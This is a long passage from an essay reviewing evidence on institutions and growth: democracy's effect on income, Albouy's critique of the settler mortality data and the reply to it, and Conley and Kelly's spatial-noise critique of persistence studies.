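Democratization is followed by higher tax revenue, more children in school, lower child mortality and more economic reforms. The gain from democracy doesn't depend on how rich a country is initially, contrary to the common argument that democracy is bad for poor countries. It seems to be larger where more people have secondary schooling. When regional waves of democratization serve as the instrument, three of the four estimates for countries with little secondary schooling are slightly negative, but they are too imprecise to show that democracy does harm there.

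Eberhardt (2019), in a comment on *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, shows that dropping a few selected observations changes the results considerably. In *Revisiting the causal effect of democracy on long-run development*, Eberhardt criticizes the assumptions that democracy has the same effect everywhere and that worldwide shocks such as the 2008 financial crisis affect all countries equally. How much a country gains from democracy may depend on its education, its earlier experience of democracy and whether the transition was peaceful. When he relaxes both assumptions, he still finds a positive long-run effect, but only about half as large.

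Other studies find that democracy has no effect on income. Boix found that past income helped to predict democracy, but past democracy did not help to predict income. *The Formation and Development of Liberal Democracies* (2020) reports the same pattern. Between 2001 and 2022, more democratic countries also tended to grow more slowly, which was not the case in the 1980s and 1990s. This simple correlation may partly reflect catch-up growth in many poor autocracies, but it is still a reason not to assume that a gain of 20 percent holds in every period.

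Even a 20 percent gain, which is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year for 25 years, is small compared with the 63-fold gap between the richest and poorest countries. Democracy could be well worth having for its economic benefits and still explain very little of that gap.

All these comparisons rely on governments' own figures, which dictators have more freedom to invent. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official growth with changes in the night-time light that satellites detect. For the same increase in light, autocracies report more growth than democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so a reported 5 percent would mean actual growth of about 3.7 percent.

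Light is a rough measure of output, and the size of the correction surely varies from one dictatorship to another. But overstated growth makes the countries that stayed authoritarian look better than they were, so *Democracy Does Cause Growth* may understate the gain from democratizing. The overstatement also inflates the record of growth under dictators that Glaeser and colleagues cite.

### China

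China is the hardest case for both sides. Between 1980 and 2012 it grew from a severely poor country into the world's second-largest economy, under a party that never allowed a competitive national election. Correcting for exaggerated statistics would reduce the estimated growth but not eliminate it.

In *The 2024 Nobel Laureates are not only wrong about China* (The Ideas Letter, 2024), the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang recounts how Acemoglu and Robinson explain China's growth in *Why Nations Fail*. They say that Mao's death was a critical juncture at which Deng built a coalition for reform, that a very poor country can grow quickly under extractive institutions by catching up, and that this growth will eventually run out. They also give luck some credit. Ang replies that most poor countries failed to catch up even though they all had room to.

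Ang's own explanation is that China's institutions changed a great deal without a change of regime. Deng introduced collective leadership at the top, let citizens complain about corruption and bad administration, and gave local governments room to experiment. These partial checks on power inside a one-party state were easy to reverse, and Xi Jinping reversed many of them after 2012.

This account preserves the idea that institutions matter, but it weakens the theory. If a one-party state can be inclusive enough for three decades of rapid growth, we can't use inclusiveness to predict which countries will grow unless we can measure it beforehand. Otherwise we could easily credit any fast-growing autocracy with some inclusive feature after the fact.

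Power became more concentrated as China grew richer, which is a problem for modernization theory. Treisman pointed out that China's income was still below $15,000 per person in 2016, a level at which dictatorship is quite common. That defence is weakening as China grows. An economy that starts at $15,000 and grows by 5 percent a year passes $25,000 in under eleven years, and the only autocracies above that level have been Singapore and the oil states. Treisman could answer that the test will come when Xi leaves office. But if the theory allows decades to pass before the right trigger lets higher income have its effect, no single country can provide much evidence against it.

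### Elections are not property rights

China and South Korea also show that democracy and secure property rights don't always occur together. Acemoglu distinguishes political institutions, which determine who holds power and what limits it, from economic institutions such as property rights, contract law and public education. The settler mortality estimate concerns the risk of expropriation, which falls under economic institutions, whereas *Income and Democracy* and *Democracy Does Cause Growth* are about elections and political rights.

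Evidence about democracy therefore doesn't settle the question of protection from expropriation, or vice versa. If democracy raises income by 20 percent, that neither confirms nor undermines the much larger effect that the 2001 article attributes to protection from expropriation. Growth might also pay for better courts even if it doesn't make countries hold elections. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Bangladesh, Indonesia, Kyrgyzstan and Nepal all counted as democracies in 2010 under their own measure, despite corruption and weak states, and they say that elections alone would not turn North Korea into South Korea.

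Constraints on the executive fall between the two kinds of institution, and the evidence on them is mixed. Boix found that income predicts later constraints in his data since 1820, but Glaeser and colleagues found no effect over five-year intervals. The difference in period may explain the disagreement, as it seems to for democracy.

### How strong is a loop that runs both ways?

On this evidence, causation most plausibly runs in both directions. Income probably helps democracy over decades, at least outside the former colonies, and democracy probably raises income somewhat. But the two form a strong loop, driving each other upwards in rich countries and holding each other down in poor ones, only if both effects are large.

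Boix's estimate is that one log point of income eventually adds about 0.20 to the democracy score. According to *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, a full change from dictatorship to democracy eventually adds about 0.21 to log income. An initial gain of one log point therefore comes back as 0.20 × 0.21, or about 0.04, and after every further round the total is

1 / (1 − 0.04) ≈ 1.04.

The feedback loop adds only about 4 percent to the original gain, or about 7 percent with Treisman's larger twenty-year estimate for competitive elections. The calculation treats different measures of democracy as if they were the same, but no reasonable adjustment would raise 0.04 close to 1, the level a change would need to sustain itself.

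A feedback loop through property rights could be much stronger. If each log point of income improved a country's expropriation rating by half a point, which is a guess, then under the settler mortality estimate of 0.94, each round of feedback would add 0.47 of the previous round's gain. The total gain would be nearly double the initial one. This result depends on the disputed estimate and on an effect of income on property rights that none of these studies measures.

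The vicious circle also depends on who gets the wealth, not necessarily on average income. A ruler with oil wells can keep it going while the country as a whole becomes richer, but growth may break it if the ruler's power depends on educated workers and taxpayers.

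## Are the settler mortality data good enough?

The settler mortality estimate of 0.94, and most attempts to correct it for schooling or disease, use the same list of 64 death rates. The economist David Albouy began checking that list against its sources in 2004. He finds so many doubtful figures that he thinks nobody can use the list to separate the effect of settler mortality from that of geography, climate or culture, though he accepts that West Africa and the Caribbean were deadly for Europeans. The *American Economic Review* published his critique in 2012, with a reply from Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson.

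### Death rates from somewhere else

Only 28 of the 64 countries have a death rate from within their own borders. The 2001 article gave each of the other 36 a rate from a place that its authors judged to have a similar disease environment. Albouy objects that neighbouring countries often have very different rates, such as 17.7 deaths per thousand a year in Malaysia and 170 in Indonesia. If disease varied that much, one country's rate is a poor guide to its neighbour's, and if it varied less, many of the differences in the data are errors.

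The mortality rates for Mali and six other African countries come from French expeditions in what is now western Mali. Yellow fever killed 49 percent of one expedition in September and October 1878. Mali's yearly rate of 2,940 per thousand is that two-month rate of 490 multiplied by six. Curtin, the historian who reported the 49 percent figure, thought that about the same share would have died over a full year, because survivors became immune. The 2001 article used rates from later expeditions for the other six countries, 400 for Niger and 280 for Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Gabon, Angola and Uganda.

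Albouy thinks the economists misread old colonial names. Curtin listed the later rates under "Haut-Senegal-Niger" and "French Soudan", territories that once included Niger and Burkina Faso as well as Mali. Using an actual neighbour's rate for Niger would not have settled the matter either, because Niger borders both Algeria, with a rate of 78.2, and Nigeria, with 2,004.

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, answer that the choice hardly matters. Assigning the rate of 400 to Mali, Burkina Faso and Cameroon changes the first-stage coefficient from −0.61 to −0.62. They also found that British insurers in the 1850s charged Europeans an extra 120 shillings for Central Africa, the same as for most of West Africa and twice the charge for civilians in India. This is decent evidence that Central Africa was dangerous, but not that its death rate was 280.

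The rates for 16 Latin American countries come from the deaths of 19 bishops in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The demographer Hector Gutierrez had grouped the bishops' cities by temperature:

| Temperature | Bishops at risk | Deaths in ten years | Yearly deaths per 1,000 | Rate in the 2001 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 24 | 4 | 16.7 | 71 |
| Medium | 28.5 | 5 | 17.5 | 78.1 |
| High | 30.5 | 10 | 32.8 | 163.3 |

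With so few deaths, the differences between the three regions could easily be due to chance. Nor do the bishops' rates differ significantly from the 18.3 per thousand among Swedish men of similar age. Bishops lived more comfortably than soldiers, so the 2001 article scaled their rates up. French soldiers in Mexico in 1862–63 died at a rate of 71, and 71 / 16.7 is about 4.25. (The last rate in the table is higher than 4.25 × 32.8 because of a further adjustment to match the army's way of counting.)

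The factor of 4.25 depends on which region's bishops are compared with the French soldiers. Albouy points out that the soldiers were on campaign and spent much of their time in Veracruz, which is hot. He converts their death rate to an annual rate of 61 and divides it by the bishops' rate for hot regions, which gives a factor of 1.86. The coolest region would then have a rate of about 31 instead of 71.

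In their reply, Acemoglu and colleagues try other sources for Latin America. For the healthiest countries, scaling the bishops' rates to soldiers in Jamaica gives 56.5, insurance premiums give 30.5, and the deaths of British sailors at South American naval stations give about 15, the same as in the United States. The first-stage coefficient without controls stays between −0.54 and −0.59 in all three cases, so it doesn't depend much on the factor of 4.25, even though the possible rates differ almost fivefold. The version using sailors' deaths drops 11 countries and becomes very imprecise after adjusting for continent.

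Hong Kong's listed mortality rate of 14.9 makes it look as healthy as the United States. That rate comes from a British force that spent 107 days in 1860 campaigning near Beijing, 1,200 miles away, and would be about 51 if converted to a yearly rate. British soldiers stationed in Hong Kong in peacetime died at a rate of 285 between 1842 and 1845, 19 times the listed rate. The log difference between 285 and 14.9 is 2.95, so with a first-stage coefficient of −0.61, using the higher rate would lower Hong Kong's predicted expropriation rating by 1.8 points.

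Acemoglu and colleagues found the 285 figure themselves, but they doubt it is typical. It covers only a few years, may include deaths from other causes, and may be too high because some soldiers arrived sick. Other records for British troops in China around 1860 give rates of 42 to 52. They argue that when figures conflict, researchers should average them or try each in turn rather than treat Hong Kong as missing. That seems right, but none of these figures is close to 14.9.

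### Barracks and campaigns

Random mistakes like these would weaken the first stage without necessarily creating a false result. More seriously, Albouy argues that some errors follow a pattern. Some rates come from soldiers in barracks and others from soldiers on campaign, who had worse food, water and shelter. According to Curtin, campaigning usually more than doubled deaths from malaria and raised deaths from typhoid at least sevenfold. Even in the Netherlands, British troops on campaign in 1809 died at a rate of 332, while barracks rates in Europe were usually below 25.

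Suppose two colonies are equally healthy, and soldiers in barracks would die at a rate of 20 in both, but the list gives a barracks rate of 20 for one and a campaign rate of 80 for the other. If colonies with campaign rates also tend to have weak property rights today, the list will show a link between mortality and institutions that has nothing to do with disease. The same error will link mortality to low income.

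Albouy finds that the list uses campaign rates more often for countries with weaker property rights and lower incomes. It uses a barracks rate of 16.3 for Malta but a campaign rate of 78.2 for both Algeria and Morocco, although Curtin thought Algeria's rate fell close to those of the Mediterranean islands within a decade or so. It uses a barracks rate of 15 for the United States, but English settlers in Virginia died at a rate of about 283 between 1618 and 1624, mostly from dysentery and typhoid.

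A few African rates come from labourers whom colonial authorities forced to work far from home. The Congo's rate of 240 is the highest recorded for these labourers, whose average was 100. Acemoglu and colleagues consider the maximum a cautious estimate for Europeans, who had less immunity. But the rates for soldiers are averages, so they aren't directly comparable with a maximum for labourers.

### What happens to the first stage

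Albouy first adjusts the standard errors because the 64 countries share only 36 different mortality rates and so aren't independent. This raises the first-stage standard error from 0.13 to 0.17 and lowers the F-statistic from about 22 to 12 or 13.

He then makes two changes. He drops the 36 countries with rates from elsewhere, and he adds controls for whether a rate comes from a campaign or from labourers. Whenever he drops countries, he also lowers Mali's rate from 2,940 to 280. The table gives his first-stage estimates, with standard errors in brackets:

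| Data | Countries | No other controls | Adjusting for latitude | Without the Neo-Europes | Adjusting for continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | −0.61 (0.17) | −0.52 (0.19) | −0.40 (0.17) | −0.44 (0.20) |
| Rates from elsewhere dropped | 28 | −0.59 (0.24) | −0.37 (0.26) | −0.26 (0.21) | −0.25 (0.23) |
| Source controls added | 64 | −0.45 (0.18) | −0.39 (0.20) | −0.31 (0.17) | −0.37 (0.22) |
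| Both changes | 28 | −0.29 (0.25) | −0.08 (0.27) | −0.06 (0.22) | −0.16 (0.26) |

Dropping the 36 countries barely changes the simple relationship, although it makes the estimate less precise. The estimates shrink when the regressions also adjust for geography or exclude the Neo-Europes. A smaller sample would explain larger standard errors, but not smaller estimates. If the discarded rates were only noisier than the rest, dropping them should have strengthened the relationship.

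Outside Africa, the first-stage estimate depends heavily on the Neo-Europes. Among the thirteen non-African countries with their own mortality rates, the coefficient is −1.00 (0.28). Without Canada, New Zealand and the United States, it shrinks to −0.32 (0.23). Albouy would exclude these countries because Europeans brought "their entire civilization" to them, not just property rights. But they are the clearest examples of what the theory describes. Excluding them avoids the objection about education and know-how, but it also removes much of the variation that the theory is supposed to explain.

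### How a confidence interval becomes infinite

With both of Albouy's changes and no other controls, the estimated effect of institutions is 1.34 and the first stage is −0.29. The slope between mortality and income is therefore 1.34 × −0.29, or about −0.39. Assume for the moment that −0.39 is exactly right. The first stage has a standard error of 0.25, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.78 to 0.20:

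| True first stage | Implied effect of institutions |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | 0.5 |
| −0.29 | 1.34 |
| −0.10 | 3.9 |
| −0.01 | 39 |
| 0.01 | −39 |
| 0.10 | −3.9 |
| 0.20 | −1.95 |

As the first stage approaches zero, the implied effect grows without limit, and it changes sign when the first stage crosses zero. The data are therefore compatible with any effect above 0.5 or below about −2. Albouy's Anderson–Rubin interval, which also allows for error in the income slope, contains everything above 0.46 and everything below −0.44. The conventional formula gives an interval of −0.54 to 3.22, which makes the data look much more informative than they are.

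This interval is infinite but still excludes zero. If the exclusion restriction holds and institutions have no effect, mortality should be unrelated to income, and the data reject that. But when the slope of income on mortality is also uncertain, the interval includes every number. This happens in all seven other versions in which Albouy makes both changes and also adds controls or leaves out the Neo-Europes.

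Acemoglu and colleagues usually disregard the negative half of such intervals because large negative effects make no economic sense. That is fair, but large positive effects can be just as absurd. Albouy calculates that if the effect were 2 and Mexico had the property rights of the United States, Mexico would be more than 40 times as rich as the United States. An interval from 0.46 to infinity is evidence that institutions matter, but it puts no upper limit on the size of their effect.

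### What the reply establishes

Acemoglu and colleagues looked for other evidence on all 36 assigned rates in medical reports, disease maps and insurance tables. Some of it agrees well. Australia's assigned rate of 8.55 came from New Zealand, and a British report from 1847 gives about 14. Other sources agree less closely. Guyana's assigned rate of 32 came from French Guiana, but British troops in Guyana itself died at a rate of 84. The Bahamas' assigned rate of 85 came from other Caribbean islands, but troops in the Bahamas, who averaged only 27 men, died at a rate of 189.

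The insurers thought West Africa was more dangerous than the West Indies, and the West Indies more dangerous than India. This ranking supports the broad pattern in the mortality data and makes it hard to justify discarding every Latin American country. It is much weaker evidence for precise differences between neighbouring countries, because insurers often set one premium for a whole region.

They also object to how Albouy classified campaigns. He treats New Zealand's rate as a barracks rate, although Curtin describes heavy campaigning there, with more deaths from battle and accidents than from disease. He does the same with Hong Kong's rate, which comes from a field force. Correcting these two classifications changes the first-stage coefficient with Albouy's source controls from −0.45 to −0.52. Reclassifying nine more countries brings it to −0.60, close to its original value.

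The first two corrections are convincing, but some of the others are not. For example, Acemoglu and colleagues reclassify the United States because its army fought several wars against Native Americans in the 1830s, including a long one in Florida. But the American rate comes from troops in the North, in what Johnson himself calls "peacetime conditions". One can find some fighting almost anywhere in a colonial empire. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the distinction between campaigning and peacetime is meaningless. It may be impossible to apply consistently, but campaigning could still have affected death rates.

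### Gambia and the cap at 250

The reply is most effective on extreme death rates. Gambia's rate is 1,470, because fevers killed 279 British soldiers between May 1825 and December 1826 in a force that seldom had more than 120 men. Yet its expropriation rating is higher than Chile's, despite coups in 1981 and 1994. One such case has little influence in a sample of 64 countries but a lot in a sample of 28. Without Gambia, the first-stage coefficient adjusted for continent goes from −0.31 to −0.48, and its standard error falls from 0.20 to 0.13. Albouy lowered Mali's rate because it came from an epidemic but left Gambia's alone, which is hard to defend.

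Acemoglu and colleagues prefer to cap the rates at 250 deaths per 1,000 a year. The British army statistician Alexander Tulloch had estimated this as the average for West Africa, which he considered the deadliest region for Europeans. They argue that people who expect a one-in-four chance of dying within a year will not settle, so a higher risk would make no difference. If the original rates are a valid instrument, the capped rates are too.

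The cap changes the rates of 15 countries, all in Africa. It makes the argument about Mali irrelevant, since rates of 280, 400 and 2,940 all become 250. With all 64 countries, the first-stage coefficient strengthens from −0.61 to −0.94, and the F-statistic, adjusted for shared rates, rises from 12 to 28.

The next table gives the Anderson–Rubin intervals that Acemoglu and colleagues calculate for the effect of institutions. "Or more" means an interval has no upper limit. Such intervals also contain negative values, which Acemoglu and colleagues leave out.

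| Data | No controls | Adjusting for continent | Adjusting for continent and latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 countries | 0.66 to 1.72 | 0.52 to 4.87 | 0.44 or more |
| 64 countries, capped | 0.60 to 1.19 | 0.45 to 1.43 | 0.30 to 1.53 |
| Albouy's 28 countries | 0.60 to 1.82 | 0.47 or more | 0.12 or more |
| The same 28, capped | 0.59 to 1.35 | 0.39 to 1.93 | −0.35 to 4.35 |
| 27 countries, without Gambia | 0.55 to 1.02 | 0.37 to 1.38 | 0.09 to 1.71 |
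| The same 27, capped | 0.56 to 1.07 | 0.34 to 1.27 | −0.13 to 1.35 |

The cap makes the intervals finite, but the interval for Albouy's 28 countries, with adjustments for continent and latitude, still includes zero. The claim that the original results survive even in his sample is therefore mostly right, but too strong.

Albouy calls the cap "ad hoc" and says that it removes the variation within Africa that doesn't fit the theory. He has a point, because Acemoglu and colleagues introduced it in 2005, partly in response to his criticism. But caps of 100, 350 and 400 give similar results, so the findings don't depend on choosing one particular number. The reasoning about settlers is also persuasive. Without a cap, the step from 250 deaths to 1,470 counts as much on the log scale as the step from 43 to 250, but it is unlikely to have mattered as much to people deciding where to live.

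### Which choices matter most

Treating extreme rates differently changes the results more than correcting any single country does. With all 64 countries and the cap, the first-stage estimate is still −0.77 (0.21) under Albouy's own classification of campaigns. A clear result also doesn't require all 36 disputed rates. If only the 11 disputed countries in West and Central Africa are left out, the estimated effect without the cap is 0.87, with an interval of 0.62 to 1.62.

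The relationship disappears only if one discards most of the countries, keeps Gambia's rate as it is, and controls for campaigns as Albouy defines them. There is an argument for each choice, but 28 observations are few for an analysis that combines all three. Including every country and capping the rates seems more reasonable to me, although that was not the analysis that made the 2001 article famous.

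The data are good enough to rank broad regions by how deadly they were for Europeans, but they distinguish neighbours poorly. The cap can't fix errors at the low end of the list, which includes Hong Kong. Regions that differ in settler mortality also differ in climate, farming and present disease, so the less we can trust comparisons between neighbours, the more the result depends on the exclusion restriction.

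### The estimates for 1995 and 2023

In his Nobel lecture, Johnson repeats the analysis with the insurance-based rates for Latin America and the cap at 250. Venezuela drops out because it lacks recent income data, which leaves 63 countries. He also has to change the measure of institutions, because Political Risk Services has altered its categories since 2001. He replaces the expropriation rating with the average of the company's scores for corruption, law and order, and bureaucratic quality, on a scale up to 6. One point on this scale isn't equivalent to one point in the 2001 article, so the new estimates can't be compared directly with that article's 0.94.

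The table gives the effect of one point on log income, the first-stage F-statistic and the Anderson–Rubin interval:

| Countries and controls | Effect, 1995 | F | Interval | Effect, 2023 | F | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 | 1.07 | 19.4 | 0.75 to 1.68 | 1.03 | 58.5 | 0.80 to 1.32 |
| All, adjusting for latitude | 1.23 | 9.5 | 0.75 to 2.54 | 1.20 | 32.4 | 0.89 to 1.66 |
| 59, without the Neo-Europes | 1.84 | 5.2 | 1.01 to 7.30 | 1.33 | 29.6 | 0.97 to 1.88 |
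| 36, without Africa | 0.56 | 38.3 | 0.38 to 0.80 | 0.67 | 49.5 | 0.46 to 0.92 |
| All, adjusting for continent | 0.72 | 10.8 | 0.42 to 1.22 | 0.88 | 17.1 | 0.57 to 1.32 |
| All, adjusting for continent and latitude | 0.79 | 6.7 | 0.40 to 1.69 | 1.09 | 12.5 | 0.67 to 1.85 |

Every interval is finite and excludes zero. The F-statistic for 2023 is above 10 in every row, so a weak instrument is no longer much of a worry with these data. Johnson doesn't mention an adjustment for countries that share a death rate in the notes to the tables. In the 2011 tables, that adjustment lowered the F-statistic for the same mortality series from 32 to 25, so it probably wouldn't change the conclusion here.

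The results have held up over three decades, which Johnson considers striking, but the 2023 estimates are not an independent test. They use the same death rates and nearly all the same former colonies, and most countries that were relatively rich in 1995 still are. A direct effect of climate or of the settlers' education on income could have lasted just as long as an effect of institutions.

As in the 2001 article, the estimated effect depends heavily on the sample. In 2023, a one-point increase in the institutions score multiplies income by about 3.8 when the Neo-Europes are excluded and by about 1.9 when Africa is excluded. The intervals for these two estimates don't overlap in either 1995 or 2023. Comparing them isn't a formal test because the samples share many countries, but a single estimate for all former colonies may be misleading even if every death rate is correct.

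### What other economists think

Buchner, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Scientific Consensus*, asked 352 experts which side they agreed with. The researchers invited 3,022 scholars, mostly because they had cited one of the papers in the debate or related work, and 309 (10.2 percent) took part. Another 43 participants came from professional mailing lists. Participants read short, neutral summaries of the original article, the critique and the reply, then placed themselves on a scale from −10 (full agreement with Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson) to +10 (full agreement with Albouy).

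About 38 percent of participants leaned towards Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 51 percent towards Albouy and 11 percent towards neither. The average answer was 0.76, barely on Albouy's side, and answers were spread across the whole scale. Participants who knew Albouy's paper better tended to favour him, and those who knew the reply better tended to favour Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson.

Buchner and colleagues acknowledge that the response rate was low and that critics of the 2001 article may have been more willing to take part. Many participants knew the original article much better than the two later papers. The survey ran from March to May 2024, several months before the Nobel Prize, so the award can't have influenced the answers, though it may have changed some minds since.

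The same experts agreed very strongly that institutions matter for development. They were much less convinced by the link from settler mortality to institutions and by the 2001 estimates. Most of them evidently believe institutions matter for other reasons, and would still believe it if the settler mortality data proved useless.

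## Are the long-run historical correlations real?

Much of the other evidence that institutions matter comes from persistence studies, which relate present outcomes in a place to events or conditions there long ago. The 2001 article on settler mortality is one of the best known. Others link the slave trade to incomes in Africa, medieval pogroms to votes for the Nazi party, and colonial forced labour to poverty in Peru. Many report relationships that seem too strong to be due to chance. Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, first questioned whether the relationships are as strong as they look. Conley and Kelly (2024) developed the criticism in a paper with the same title, published in a journal in 2025.

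### Why neighbouring places are not separate evidence

A regression normally treats each place as separate evidence, but nearby places share soil, weather, markets and often rulers. Once we know that Belgium is rich, learning that the Netherlands is rich too adds little. Kelly (2021), in *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*, suggests picturing incomes as heights on a map. Rich places border on rich places, so the map has broad hills and valleys. An unrelated variable, such as medieval heresy trials, forms another landscape of the same kind. If we lay one over the other, the hills in one will often fall on hills or valleys in the other. This can easily happen by chance because each landscape has only a few hills, but the regression counts every town on a hill as separate confirmation that the two variables are related.

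Conley and Kelly measured the problem by scattering 250 imaginary towns across a square. They gave each town a "historical" value and a "modern" value from two independent random patterns, in which neighbours were about as similar as they are in real data. Then they regressed one value on the other many times and recorded the t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. Researchers usually call a result significant if the t-statistic is beyond about 2 in either direction.

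| Size of the t-statistic | Expected share if towns were independent | Share in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 5% | 38% |
| Above 3 | 0.3% | 21% |
| Above 4 | 0.006% | 8% |

The two patterns were unrelated, yet 38 percent of the runs gave a "significant" result. The t-statistic would have to exceed 4.4 to keep false positives to 5 percent. The similarity between neighbours multiplies the variance of the towns' average by about 20.5, so for estimating that average, the 250 towns provide only as much information as 250 / 20.5, or about 12, independent ones.

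The simulation leaves out broad trends, which make misleading correlations even more likely. In Italy, for example, many things change from north to south, so any two of them will be correlated across towns, whether or not one affects the other.

### Thirty studies, retested

Conley and Kelly took one of the main regressions from each of 30 persistence studies in leading journals. They first added simple controls for broad geographic trends. For global studies, these were the World Bank's regions and distance from the equator, and for smaller areas, a curved surface in longitude and latitude. Ten of the 30 results stopped being significant at the 5 percent level, even though Conley and Kelly kept each study's own method of calculating standard errors.

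To check the standard errors, Conley and Kelly used placebos. These were artificial historical variables, generated by computer, that varied across the map much as the real one did but had no connection with the outcome. With a sound method, about 5 percent of placebos should be significant at the 5 percent level. In the original regressions, the share was above 10 percent for 21 of the 24 studies they could check this way.

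Conley and Kelly's own method tries to fix both problems. It removes broad trends by fitting a surface that can bend from north to south and from east to west across the map. It then divides the map into a few large blocks, usually four, and treats only the blocks as independent of one another. Most neighbours fall in the same block, so their similarity no longer inflates the result. They use placebos again to choose a number of blocks that keeps false positives close to 5 percent. With only four blocks, the margin of error is estimated imprecisely, so the t-statistic has to exceed 3.2 instead of 2.

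Only 2 of the 30 results remain significant at the 5 percent level, and 4 at the 10 percent level. If none of the 30 effects existed, chance alone would produce about 1.5 and 3, respectively. One of the two results significant at the 5 percent level connects the Spanish Inquisition's activity to local incomes today, and the other connects folk tales about tricksters to trust.

But a test this demanding will also miss many real effects. Conley and Kelly stress that they aren't disproving any particular study, and that other regressions in the same papers may hold up better. The effects of history could be enormous or trivial, they write, and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". Kelly points out that a statistically insignificant effect need not be small. An estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1.5 is not significant, but it has about a 90 percent chance of being larger than a "highly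 significant" 0.15.

### The settler mortality result

Conley and Kelly tested the first stage of the 2001 article, which is the relationship between settler mortality and the expropriation rating. They did not test the relationship between mortality and income, or the final estimate of 0.94. The table gives the p-value, the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if there were really none.

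| Version of the regression | p-value |
|---|---|
| As in the 2001 article | Below 0.001 |
| Adjusting for world region and distance from the equator | 0.25 |
| Adjusting for the flexible surface | 0.21 |
| Adjusting for the flexible surface, with standard errors based on four blocks | 0.34 |

(The p-value for "Reversal of Fortune" also rises, from 0.002 to 0.19, after adjusting for region and latitude.)

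Broad geographic trends are the main problem here, since the result weakens before any correction for similarity between neighbours. When Conley and Kelly used placebos that imitated only the local pattern of settler mortality, 0.3 percent of them did as well as the real death rates. Kelly's earlier placebos also imitated patterns across thousands of kilometres, and 28 percent of those did as well.

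Conley and Kelly also generated artificial expropriation ratings that were random except for keeping the real ratings' differences between regions and latitudes. About 35 percent of these had at least as strong a relationship with settler mortality as the real ratings. So these geographic differences alone can produce the relationship, even if mortality had no effect on expropriation risk.

### Do regional controls remove what the theory is about?

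A defender of the theory could answer that disease varied by region. Settlers died at much higher rates in West Africa than in North America, and according to the theory, this is why the two regions' institutions differ. Region and latitude account for 55 percent of the variation in settler mortality, so adjusting for them discards more than half of the evidence. The World Bank's standard list also puts the United States and Canada in their own region, so adjusting for its regions removes the contrast between North and Latin America, one of the main things the theory was meant to explain.

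Four invented colonies show what is at stake:

| Colony | Log settler mortality | Institutions score |
|---|---|---|
| North, first colony | 2 | 8 |
| North, second colony | 3 | 8 |
| South, first colony | 5 | 5 |
| South, second colony | 6 | 5 |

Across all four colonies, each additional log point of mortality goes with a score 0.9 points lower. Within each region, the score does not vary with mortality. Colonizers may have chosen institutions for a whole region according to how deadly it was, in which case the theory is right and the regional control hides the effect. But any other difference between North and South that affected the score could produce the same table. Adding more colonies to the two regions would not show which explanation is right, because there would still be only one comparison between North and South.

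In the real data, the relationship doesn't just become less precise. Adding the flexible surface cuts the estimated effect of mortality on the ratings by more than half. Discarding useful variation would not by itself shrink the estimate, but errors in the death rates could. The surface accounts for 46 percent of the variation in settler mortality, while errors that differ randomly from country to country would mostly remain in the other 54 percent. Suppose such errors make up 37 percent of all the variation. Genuine differences in mortality are then 63 percent of the variation before the adjustment and

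(63 − 46) / 54 ≈ 31 percent

after it, which would halve the estimate even if the theory were correct. That is a lot of error, but it isn't out of the question when more than half of the death rates come from other countries.

The objection is therefore partly right. Regional controls make the test depend on differences between neighbours, which the mortality data measure badly, so failing the test is only weak evidence against the theory. Acemoglu and colleagues' later estimates, which cap the death rates, hold up after adjusting for continent, an adjustment that still allows comparisons between the United States and Mexico. But without regional controls, the 64-country sample mostly compares a handful of regions, and the p-value below 0.001 greatly overstates the strength of that evidence.

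### No agreed correction

Economists know that standard errors need correcting when neighbours are alike, but they have not settled on a method. The most common one, which Conley introduced in 1999, allows for correlation between places up to a chosen distance. Lehner (2026), in *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors*, notes that no formal guidance exists for choosing this distance. Lehner finds that as the distance grows, the standard error rises and then falls, because pairs of places too far apart to be related add only noise and dilute the correlation between those that are. This contradicts researchers' usual assumption that a longer distance is more cautious.

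Lehner's example is a regression of the Black share of the population on the Hispanic share across 3,108 counties in the United States. The estimate is −0.117 in every row:

| Distance allowed for correlation | Standard error | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.010 | −11.5 |
| 25 km | 0.011 | −11.1 |
| 500 km | 0.077 | −1.5 |
| 980 km | 0.088 | −1.3 |
| 2,500 km | 0.056 | −2.1 |

The result is significant with a cutoff of 2,500 km, which a researcher might choose to be safe, but not with one of 500 km. Lehner proposes using the distance at which the correlation between the regression's errors first reaches zero, which is 980 km here. In simulations with unrelated variables at the same county locations, this method gave false positives 5 to 13 percent of the time, compared with 24 to 32 percent for 2,500 km. This is a clear improvement, but the method assumes researchers have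 already removed any broad trends, so it can't determine whether regional controls belong in the settler mortality regression.

For that regression too, the choice among standard corrections can determine whether the relationship looks very strong or insignificant. In Kelly's comparison, the t-statistic for the settler mortality study starts at 3.7 without regional controls. Conley's 1999 correction gives between 3.8 and 4.1, depending on the distance, and methods based on four to eight large blocks give between 1.6 and 2.2.

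In *Persistence*, Voth (2020) defends this kind of research, although he agrees that researchers often pick out favourable results or credit the wrong cause. Income per person in 1500 accounts for about 20 percent of the variation in countries' incomes in 1998, so something evidently lasts. He trusts a study more when it explains how an effect passed from one generation to the next. For example, Africans whose ethnic groups lost many people to the slave trade are less trusting even if they have moved elsewhere, so their present surroundings are unlikely to be the cause.

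Voth is much more doubtful about a study that predicts present incomes from technology in 1000 BC, because that technology hardly predicts how advanced the same places were in 1500. Conley and Kelly's test supports his doubt, since the study's p-value rises from 0.002 to 0.83 once they adjust for region and latitude. But Voth also says that economic geography is hard to rule out as an alternative explanation for the findings of a whole class of persistence studies.

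### Forced labour in Peru

Researchers can partly control for geography by comparing places on either side of an old boundary. Climate and soil rarely change abruptly at an administrative line, so a sudden difference in income there is more likely to come from institutions. This comparison requires the two sides to have been alike before the boundary was drawn. Voth gives the example of East Germany, which already had lower church attendance and more women in paid work than the west before 1945, so some of what looks like a legacy of communism predates it.

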